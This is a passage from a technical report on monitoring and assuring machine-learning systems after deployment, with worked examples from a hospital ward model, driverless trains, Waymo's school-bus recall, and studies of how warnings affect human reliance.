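Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives, would only add the observations and leave belief at 0.85. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from it because, they argue, a violation may require immediate action, whereas a lack of violations is only weak evidence of safety. Their concern is justified when there are already many observations. After 10,000 observations for the claim and none against it, ten violations in a row would lower belief from 0.9998 to 0.9988 by addition alone, but to 0.17 with the penalty.

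This makes belief a good alarm, but it no longer estimates how often the system detects people. It also depends on an arbitrary window length. Three violations move 25 percent of the belief with a ten-frame window and 14 percent with a twenty-frame window. Other methods can also react quickly. A Bayesian model that allows the miss rate to change would give more weight to recent misses, and a cumulative-sum chart with the settings described earlier would raise an alarm after eight errors in a row. An operator who uses the penalty should also keep the plain counts, because the claim of 1 percent is about a rate.

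The way confidence grows is a bigger problem. The monitor counts a frame with no cones as a success, so the same rule on a train would raise confidence with every stretch of empty track. The method also assumes that windows are independent, but consecutive windows often show nearly the same scene. Counting each encounter with a person, rather than each frame, would largely solve both problems, but the fleet would then provide only one observation a day.

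Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the rule only in a driving simulator, where the software knows the position of every cone. Belief fell when the model missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, then recovered slowly. In a short night-time scene, the monitor gathered too little evidence to remove the uncertainty.

### From one claim to the top of the argument

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate how opinions on the evidence affect the claims it supports. In their example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 result in a belief of 0.74 in the top claim. Complete belief in all three would raise it only to 0.86, because each step of reasoning has a belief of 0.95.

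Doubt about an assumption lowers belief in the top claim in the same way. Suppose the train's engineers have a belief of 0.74 in the top claim if the cameras are clean, and the claim fails if they are dirty. If belief that the cameras are clean drops to 0.6 and disbelief rises to 0.4, belief in the top claim falls to 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44.

These calculations treat the pieces of evidence as independent, but several often come from the same data set or model. Experts must also supply many of the inputs. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour. Few practitioners use these calculations so far, and Herd and colleagues report that the main concern is the extra work combined with a lack of guidance. The calculation is most useful for comparing cases, such as clean and dirty cameras, because the comparison depends less on whether 0.74 is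 exactly right.

### Separate estimates for each situation

An SPI for the whole line can stay within its limit while the detector does badly in fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (*CUBICS*, 2026) therefore divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate record for each. Combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations.

For each observation, CUBICS needs the result (detected or missed) and a probability for each situation. It then divides the result among the records. If the weather data give fog a probability of 80 percent and the model misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather. With no prior knowledge, the estimated detection rate in a situation with $r$ detections and $s$ misses is

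$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

CUBICS also calculates an overall rate by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. If fog becomes more common, this rate can fall even though the model has not changed, just as the ward model missed more patients after the chest clinic closed.

Herd and colleagues first tried CUBICS on 5,000 simulated cycles with eight known failure rates, and its estimates came close to all of them. They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 labelled road images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The results for people included:

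| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detection rate for all images does not reflect the result in fog. Only 22 people were in the fog sample, and the 95 percent interval for their detection rate is about 10 to 44 percent. The uncertainty may be greater, because some of the 22 may have been in the same picture. Herd and colleagues classify this situation as one where performance appears adequate but needs more testing. However, their figures suggest a real weakness, since even 44 percent is well below the rate in clear daylight.

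With so little data, the estimate for fog also depends on the starting assumption. It was 22 percent with a pessimistic assumption and 28 percent with an optimistic one, while the estimate for clear daylight hardly changed. Misidentifying the weather also distorts the estimates more in rare situations. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog soon became too favourable.

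Neither experiment tested how well CUBICS divides results among uncertain situations. The situation was always known to the software in the simulation and came from the labels in the road images. Another difficulty is the number of situations, since four conditions with three values each give 81. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent in every situation would take about 300 encounters each, or 24,300 in total. At one encounter a day, the train would need more than 66 years to collect these, even if they were spread evenly across the situations.

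### Rebuilding the argument when a proof changes

After a change to the system or its requirements, engineers may have to rewrite parts of the safety case's argument as well as update its numbers. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating some of this work by linking the safety case to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a precise description of a system has a certain property.

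Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. A program called FDR4 checked all 209 states in the description of the safety controller and confirmed that the controller can never get stuck. Another program, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plugin reruns PRISM and regenerates the matching part of the safety case. The plugin creates a smaller claim for each property and adds PRISM's result as evidence.

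The proofs depend on assumptions that operating data can contradict. For example, the PRISM model of the robot includes a 1 percent chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. Over four moves, the chance of entering one at least once is at most $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9 percent. If engineers estimated 2 percent per move from the robot's records, the limit would be 7.8 percent, and they would have to reconsider every claim that relied on the lower figure.

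In the full framework, monitors would reopen a claim when an assumption failed or when confidence fell below a limit such as 0.95. Engineers would then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Software could repeat the quick proofs, while people handled the difficult ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for use before release, and engineers still insert the links to monitors by hand.

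The robot in the example also has no learned components. On the train, formal verification could prove that the software applies the brakes whenever the detector reports a person. It is much harder to prove that the detector reports every person, because nobody can precisely describe all the ways a person can look in a camera image. That part of the argument still has to rely on tests and operating data.

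### What failure-free hours can show

An operator may want to argue that the trains are safe because they have run for a long time without missing anyone. If misses occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent, as for the ward model's test patients, gives the 95 percent upper limit on the rate:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

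Supporting a claim of at most one missed person per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without a miss. The fleet runs 10,000 hours a day, so this would take 300 days. The trains encounter a person once every 10,000 hours, so they would have 300 encounters in that time, which is the number needed to support the 1 percent target.

If one miss occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 474 days. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every miss. If half go unnoticed, 3 million hours support only a weaker limit of two per million hours.

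Stricter claims can take too long to demonstrate. For the aircraft collision avoidance system, demonstrating the required failure rate would take 30 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that engineers can still assure aircraft because they have prior confidence that few or no critical faults remain.

For example, suppose engineers are 95 percent confident that a program has no critical fault, and that the only alternative is a fault which causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. After 30,000 hours without a failure, which takes the fleet three days, the probability of the fault drops from 5 percent to

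$$\frac{0.05\,e^{-3}}{0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-3}} \approx 0.26\%.$$

This reasoning suits the software that applies the brakes, which could be free of critical faults. A learned detector will eventually miss someone, so engineers cannot start from the belief that it makes no errors. They can at most start from a low miss rate, and they must support it with test data.

Replacing the model weakens the evidence from earlier operating hours. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives an evaluation of a previous version as an example of evidence that may not support its claim. If the operator installs a new detector every 90 days, no version runs for more than 900,000 hours, so its operating data can at best support an upper limit of about 3.3 misses per million hours. Hours on unchanged parts, such as the brakes, still count. Engineers can also run the new model on recordings of earlier encounters, but the recordings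 are no longer an independent test if the developers have used them for training.

A change in operating conditions also weakens the evidence. Suppose it snowed during 1 percent of the 3 million hours. Those 30,000 hours support a limit no lower than 100 misses per million hours in snow. If it snows during 10 percent of the following winter, misses in snow could add 10 per million hours to the overall rate and still be consistent with the earlier record. Old data can also become less relevant with time, but CUBICS gives all past observations equal weight. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest increasing the uncertainty of a claim when no new evidence arrives.

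### Hazards that nobody thought to measure

Indicators measure only problems someone anticipated. The train's SPI compares the camera with the lidar, so it records nothing if both sensors miss a person lying between the rails under a dark blanket. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate in CUBICS also leaves out any situation that nobody has defined.

Engineers can search for gaps more thoroughly. *Assurance 2.0* recommends looking for defeaters in a safety case much as engineers look for hazards in a system. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers examine each claim, ask what could prove it wrong in service, and derive a monitor from the answer. For the train, this might lead someone to think of people lying down. This method will find more hazards than an unplanned list of indicators, but it still depends on what the engineers can imagine.

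Near-miss reporting depends less on imagination, because people can report an outcome without knowing its cause. The operator could ask staff to report every case in which a train passes within two metres of a person without braking, even if they don't know whether a blanket, a reflection or a software fault was responsible. Near misses should also be more common than accidents, so the operator can learn from them sooner. However, somebody has to notice them, and a driverless train has no driver to do so. A fall in the number of reports may also mean only that people have stopped reporting.

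The operator can also review events that nobody can explain, such as a train braking on an apparently empty track or the camera and lidar disagreeing. Each event stays in the safety case as a defeater until the team finds its cause. *Defeater Cards* asks teams to record their reasons, especially when they dismiss a doubt, so that a reviewer can check them. For example, if someone attributes a sudden stop to a bird, they should note what evidence in the recording supports this. The number of unexplained events can itself be an indicator. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the other SPIs are good enough.

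The review can give a rough estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that the next event will have a new cause. If the team has explained 200 events and six of the causes occurred only once, that chance is about 6/200, or 3 percent. The estimate applies only to events that leave a trace in the data, and the person under the blanket may not leave one. To learn about such cases, the operator needs sources outside the train, such as track inspections, police reports and staff on the platforms.

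## From alarm to repair and re-release

When the ward model's error chart sets off an alarm, the model is missing 25 of every 100 deteriorating patients instead of 13. If 100 patients deteriorate in the hospital each month, each month of delay adds 12 missed patients. A new model may take half a year, so the hospital has to protect these patients before the repair is ready, and often before it knows why the model got worse.

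### The steps after an alarm

Organisations divide this work in different ways. The hospital could do it like this:

| Step | Responsible | Record | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Engineer on duty | Time, model version and data behind the alarm | Dismissing it because earlier alarms were false |
| Judge severity | Safety manager and a senior doctor | Estimated number of patients at risk, reasons for the decision | Counting only the harm so far |
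| Contain the risk | Manager with authority to switch the model off | Each restriction, its start and the condition for lifting it | Waiting until someone has found the cause |
| Find the cause | Developers and nurses | Explanations considered, evidence for and against each | Stopping at the first plausible cause |
| Collect and label data | Data manager and doctors | Origin of each case, its label and who gave it | Collecting only the failures |
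| Change the model or its limits | Developers | Old and new versions, training data, reason for the change | Making several changes at once |
| Test | Testers who did not build the model | Results for each group, including failed attempts | Testing only the reported failure |
| Reassess | Independent assessor | Updated safety case and decision | Relying on evidence about the old model |
| Release in stages | Manager of the wards | Version in use on each ward, limits for stopping | Moving on before there are enough cases |

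The engineer first rules out simple explanations, such as late laboratory results or a new way of recording transfers to intensive care. A doctor then reads a sample of the missed cases. If the misses are real, the safety manager estimates how many extra misses to expect each month, in this case 12.

To find the cause, the developers check whether the miss rate has changed within each group of patients. Here it has not, so the cause must be the new mix of patients. If the rate had risen in every group on the day of a software update, the developers would suspect the update instead. They can check this only if the hospital has stored the model version and the time with every score.

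Collecting data is often the slowest step. About 50 lung patients now deteriorate each month, so the hospital needs six months to collect data from 300. It also needs data from stable lung patients, because a model trained only on the deteriorating ones could learn to treat lung disease itself as a reason for an alert. In the railway process designed by Zeller and colleagues, engineers check all data for inconsistent labels before training, and if the trained model misses its targets, they can return to any earlier step of the model's development.

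Investigators may later ask for all of these records. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, questioned the robotaxi company Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) about cars that had passed stopped school buses. For each incident, it asked which software version the car was running, how Waymo learned of the incident, whether the car was inside its ODD, and whether Waymo took any car off the road. For each related software change since March 2020, it asked for the date, the reason, and the versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version.

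Software can enforce part of this record-keeping. A release pipeline can block a model that misses a safety threshold or whose origin nobody can verify, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. But the 44 studies they reviewed rarely connected monitoring results, model histories and human responsibility in one working loop. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer evaluated them in realistic use.

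### Limiting the harm while the repair is under way

The system may already have switched to its fallback for individual cases, but the organisation still has to decide what the system is allowed to do in the coming weeks. The organisation can narrow the conditions in which the system can be used, return to an earlier model, add human review or withdraw the system.

Narrowing the conditions in which a system is used keeps most of its benefit. The hospital could stop using the score for lung patients and have nurses check them more often. Waymo has done something similar twice. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving where and when faster roads had a raised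 risk of flooding. It was still developing the final repair when it filed the report in May. In June, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

Such a restriction works only if the organisation can recognise the dangerous condition in advance. Waymo can check a weather forecast, and the hospital can look up a diagnosis. But the restriction will not protect a patient whose lung disease is missing from the records.

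Returning to an earlier model is quick and is a good choice when the failure began with an update, but it can make matters worse when conditions have changed. Suppose the hospital's previous model missed 9 percent of ordinary patients and 45 percent of lung patients. When lung patients made up a tenth of those who deteriorated, it missed 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 45 = 12.6 in every 100, slightly fewer than the current model's 13. Now that they make up half, it would miss 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 45 = 27, more than the current model's 25. If the hospital had relied on test results from before the clinic closed, it would have chosen the previous model, which now misses more patients.

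An earlier model also lacks every repair made since, and it may no longer fit the systems around it, for example if the laboratory now reports a blood test in different units. The developers should therefore test it on recent cases before anyone relies on it again. Sometimes no earlier version is safe. The flood recall covers Waymo software going back to March 2022, so reinstalling the previous release would not have helped.

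Human review can catch errors that nobody knows how to predict, but it takes a lot of work. If the model scores 60 lung patients every hour, it produces 1,440 scores a day, and a nurse who spent one minute on each would need the full 24 hours. The hospital would have to choose which scores to review, and a selection based on the model's output would leave out many of the low scores that are wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they see only part of the situation.

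Withdrawing the system removes its errors along with its benefits. For the ward, this is safer only if nurses without alerts would miss fewer than 25 of every 100 deteriorating patients. Nurses who have come to depend on the alerts may miss more than they did before the system was introduced. A robotaxi company has an easier decision, since its passengers can usually travel some other way.

The hospital can also combine these options. It could withhold the score for lung patients today, then run the previous model on recent cases to check whether it would be better for the other patients.

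### Why a repair can cause a new failure

After six months the developers retrain the ward model with the new lung patients. Tests show that it now misses 14 of every 100 deteriorating patients instead of 25, but the result differs between groups:

| Group | Deteriorating patients | Missed by old model | Missed by new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung patients | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| Patients recovering from surgery | 10 | 1 | 3 |
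| All others | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 14 |

The miss rate for surgical patients has tripled, which can happen because the model uses the same parameters for everyone. Many lung patients breathe fast even when they are stable, so during retraining the model learns to give less weight to a fast breathing rate. After an operation, however, fast breathing can be the first sign of trouble. The average error still falls because the gain for 50 lung patients is larger than the loss for 10 surgical patients.

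A fixed regression set guards against this. It is a collection of cases kept out of training, and every new version must do at least as well on them as the last. It should include the cases from past incidents and enough patients from each important group. With only 10 deteriorating surgical patients, a model that misses 30 percent of them would still have a 15 percent chance of missing at most one, and would then look no worse than before. With 100 patients, the developers would expect about 30 misses instead of 10, a difference that is hard to overlook.

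Regression sets become less reliable over time. Developers who see the results after every attempt will gradually fit the model to the set's cases, even without training on them. Concept drift can also make the expected answers out of date, so that a correct model fails. The team therefore has to add recent cases, review old ones, and keep a record of each version of the set so that it can still compare results.

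In shadow mode, the hospital computes scores from both the old and new models for several weeks but shows nurses only the old model's score. Doctors can concentrate on patients for whom the models disagree, which takes far less time than reviewing everyone, but they will miss errors that both models make. Outcomes alone are again a poor measure of accuracy, because successful treatment makes correct alerts look false.

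In a staged release, the hospital starts using the new model on one ward, then on a few more, and then on all of them. It decides beforehand which results would stop the release. A bad fault, such as ten times the usual number of alerts, then affects one ward for a day instead of the whole hospital. Nurses can also report changes in the model's behaviour that they find confusing.

However, a small first stage provides little evidence about rare failures. If the first ward has one deteriorating surgical patient a month, the new model, which misses 30 percent of such patients, still has a 34 percent chance of detecting all three in three months. The regression set has to catch this fault before release, because the first ward's results probably won't reveal it.

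### Approving changes in advance

Independent reassessment can take longer than all the other steps combined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers avoid some of this delay through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

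Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan generally needs a new application for the change.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes, which should be few and specific enough to test. It also specifies whether the software will make them automatically and whether every device will get the same version. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it against fixed criteria and deliver the update, including what users will be told. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each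 change, alone and in combination with the others.

For the ward model, the plan could allow retraining on newer patients with the same inputs. The protocol could require a miss rate of at most 15 percent overall and no significant increase in the miss rate for any of five named groups. The retrained model in the example misses 14 percent overall, but it would fail the protocol because its miss rate rose significantly among surgical patients, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

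A plan cannot cover changes to the intended use, such as turning a warning for nurses into a system that orders drugs by itself. A change that the plan does not list also generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself, for example to relax the 15 percent limit, generally needs one too.

A plan is therefore most useful for repairs that the manufacturer can foresee. If the makers of the ward model had anticipated a change in the patient mix, they could release a retrained model as soon as it passed the tests. If the repair needed an additional blood test as an input and the plan didn't mention one, they would have to apply again.

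The FDA no longer examines each new version before release, so safety depends more on the protocol and on whether the manufacturer follows it. A protocol that tests only the overall miss rate would have let the surgical failure through. The test data can also become outdated between the authorisation and the update, which is a reason for the plan to include rules for renewing them.

### Waymo and the school buses

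Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to software it released on 20 August and deployed broadly in mid-September.

The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Testing the new prediction method by itself could easily miss such a fault. A regression set with stopped school buses might have caught it, but Waymo does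 not say in its account whether it had one.

Several parties noticed the failures. Waymo's own monitoring detected a car passing a school bus on 22 September, which the company later identified as the first known case of the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district found its cases by reviewing its bus camera footage after an incident in Atlanta. Its bus drivers had not reported any, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

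In October, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. A company safety committee decided on 30 October to release it outside the normal schedule, and Waymo deployed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Deployment finished 56 days after the first known case, and 38 of those days passed before the committee's decision.

Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses during these eight weeks. On 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one case a student was still in the road. Some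 of the five later violations may have involved cars that still had the old software, since the release took until 17 November.

A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop driving at those hours (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo said that none of these events involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Even if that is true, it does not answer the district's narrower request, because a service can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a known fault that justifies a temporary restriction, like the one Waymo later imposed for floods.

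On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had halted operations, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. By then, all 3,067 affected cars had the new software, so the recall required no further work on them.

The violations continued. The Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, the latest on 12 January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's count rose from six in December (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025) to nine in late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

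The 12 January case had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes how the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The human check failed after the software had correctly stopped the car, and the November correction did not address that kind of error.

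The violations may have had several causes from the beginning. By early December, Austin and Atlanta had together counted 25, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall. These figures are not directly comparable, because a violation does not always lead to a citation. But Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the faulty release, so some of its violations may predate the fault. In February 2026, Waymo's safety chief told a Senate committee that the company was still examining every event and developing fixes, as quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*.

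On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

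These counts show that the November 2025 repair did not fully fix the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the repair was completed, whereas the later incidents could accumulate over almost a year. Comparing the rates would require the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which NHTSA requested for every vehicle in December 2025.

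## How monitoring supports trust in the system's guidance

A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026, but passed it after a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. When a person makes the final decision, the system has to detect doubtful cases, and the person has to respond correctly to its warnings and know how far to rely on its guidance when there is no warning.

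### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as how well the ward model's scores identify deteriorating patients. Trust is a nurse's belief about that property, and reliance is what she does with a score. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) similarly treats drivers' trust as a state of mind and reliance as the behaviour that follows from it. A nurse may also follow a score she distrusts because hospital rules require her to, or trust the score but be too busy to look at it.

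Users over-rely on a system when they accept wrong guidance and under-rely on it when they reject correct guidance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct guidance from wrong and act accordingly. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system is only complying, even though they will often be right.

As users' trust rises, over-reliance tends to increase and under-reliance tends to decrease. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared the trust that users reported with their next decisions. Across its tasks, trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at –0.74 to –0.90. These correlations are between averages at each level of trust, so the link for any single user is probably weaker.

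The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which means that people rely on the system as much as its reliability warrants. A nurse with calibrated trust would rely on the original ward model for surgical patients, because it missed only 10 percent of them, but would check lung patients herself, because it missed 40 percent. A poster advertising the hospital's AI as safe would make her trust it more for both groups.

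### From a monitoring result to a decision

If the ward's runtime monitor finds that a patient's readings are unlike any in the training data, the software has to show this where the nurse will see it, for example as a grey triangle beside the score. She has to understand that the triangle means the score may be wrong, not that the patient is in danger. She also needs time to examine the patient and the authority to call a doctor despite a low score. The warning is useless if hospital rules allow such calls only above a certain score.

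Losses at each step compound. If the nurse notices the warning triangle 90 percent of the time, understands it in 80 percent of those cases, and is free to act in 80 percent of those, she acts on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58 percent, of warnings. A monitor that catches half of the unfamiliar cases would then change what happens in only 29 percent of them.

The right display depends on how much time the person has. Pilots who lose their landing guidance 60 metres above the ground have about 16 seconds, so the display should tell them to take over and give the reasons later. A radiologist can spend a minute on the reasons, but the software may not give any. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist complained in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. A runtime monitor can tell the radiologist when the software cannot give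 a reliable answer.

### One score for trustworthiness

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues intend their trustworthiness score for people as well as for the adapting system. The score combines security, dependability, integrity and reliability, and the system would calculate it from sensor data about its surroundings and measurements of the model, such as its accuracy. The score could trigger an adaptation when the system detected or predicted an outlier, and it could also alert the development team or even the end user.

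The proposal gives no formula for combining the four components, sets no threshold and reports no test with users. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that different purposes may need different scores and that some aspects, such as ethics, are hard to measure. Their stated goal is to increase users' trust, but a useful score would have to reduce trust whenever the system got worse.

Some parts of trustworthiness may be impossible to score. In *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI*, Billeter, Denzel and colleagues recommend tracking trustworthiness continuously because it can fluctuate after release. But they know of no metric for how much control people keep over a system, and they point out that software cannot check whether an explanation makes sense to a person.

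Combining the components also hides which one is weak. If the score is a simple average, a shuttle with 0.85 on all four components gets 0.85, and so does one with 0.95 on three and 0.55 on reliability, though the second may need to stop. An average can also hide a dangerous situation, as the road-image detector's overall rate of 65 percent hid its 25 percent rate in fog, and it doesn't show whether the figure comes from twenty cases or twenty thousand. Displaying the lowest component would help, but a message such as "fog has shortened the detection distance" is much more useful to a safety driver deciding what to do.

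Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, put a related idea into a working chatbot. The software estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness $\mathcal{M}$ and the user's trust $\mathcal{H}$, both between 0 and 1, and takes the difference as a measure of miscalibration:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{H} - \mathcal{M}.$$

If $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the screen shows a prompt to verify the output carefully. If $\Delta$ is equally far below zero, the screen shows a message that the system generally performs well.

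Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, legal or financial tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. An experimenter secretly introduced flaws into the answers and entered the severity of each flaw by hand. $\mathcal{M}$ therefore reflected the experimenter's judgement rather than a measurement of the answers' quality.

Estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. When the warning to verify the output appeared without any other intervention, estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting a flaw narrowed the gap between estimated trust and $\mathcal{M}$ in all six cases of over-trust, but this is weak evidence about the users, because every correction raised $\mathcal{M}$ regardless of what they thought.

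In one session, the chatbot started with an $\mathcal{M}$ of 0.925, taken from a general test of the underlying language model, while the user's trust was 0.658. A flaw then lowered $\mathcal{M}$ to 0.730, and the gap between $\mathcal{M}$ and trust shrank from 0.267 to 0.072. The user appeared better calibrated only because the system had got worse. Ding and colleagues designed the study to find faults in their software, and it did, but without a control group it cannot show whether such a score improves decisions.

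### How much a warning can improve decisions

Monitoring can improve decisions only slightly even when users act on every warning. Suppose a system's guidance is right in 90 percent of ordinary cases and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, and one case in ten is unfamiliar. A user deciding alone is right 80 percent of the time in both kinds of case. A user who always follows the guidance is right 87 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6).

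Now add a monitor that catches half of the unfamiliar cases and falsely flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones. The user decides the flagged cases alone and follows the guidance in the rest:

$$\underbrace{0.855 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.6}_{\text{not flagged}} + \underbrace{0.095 \times 0.8}_{\text{flagged}} = 0.8755.$$

The monitor raises the overall chance of a right decision by about half a percentage point. A correct flag raises that chance by 20 points and a false flag lowers it by 10, so the monitor helps only if more than a third of its flags are correct.

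| Ordinary cases falsely flagged | Unfamiliar cases caught | Flags that are right | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 87.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 53% | 87.55% |
| 11.1% | 50% | 33% | 87.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 16% | 85.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 89.0% |

The result also depends on the user's own accuracy. If people are right in only 60 percent of unfamiliar cases, as the model is, the monitor with 5 percent false flags gives an overall accuracy of 86.55 percent, which is worse than with no monitor. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence made people more likely to accept its high-confidence recommendations but did not improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

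Users' skill can also change. If their accuracy drops from 80 to 70 percent through lack of practice, the same monitor gives 86.6 percent. This may be a realistic concern, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI then detected fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without it. Skill can also improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent between two rounds of experiments, and AI assistance that had helped in the earlier round no longer did. A team therefore has to review its thresholds when the users change, even if the model stays the same.

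The calculation also assumes that someone who decides a flagged case alone does as well as someone who never had AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions.

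On the diagnoses that the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time without AI, 50 percent when they saw the wrong prediction, and 55 percent when the software withheld it. Withholding the prediction recovered less than half of the loss. Clinicians who saw the message that the prediction had been withheld also left untreated more conditions that needed treatment, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that the message contained no information about the patient. Some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

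In the worked example, a loss of 7 points in the flagged cases would lower the result from 87.55 to 86.9 percent, just below the result without a monitor. A real monitor might do worse than the one in the experiment, which used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. As a result, only about 11 percent of the withheld predictions were correct.

### What people do when guidance gets worse

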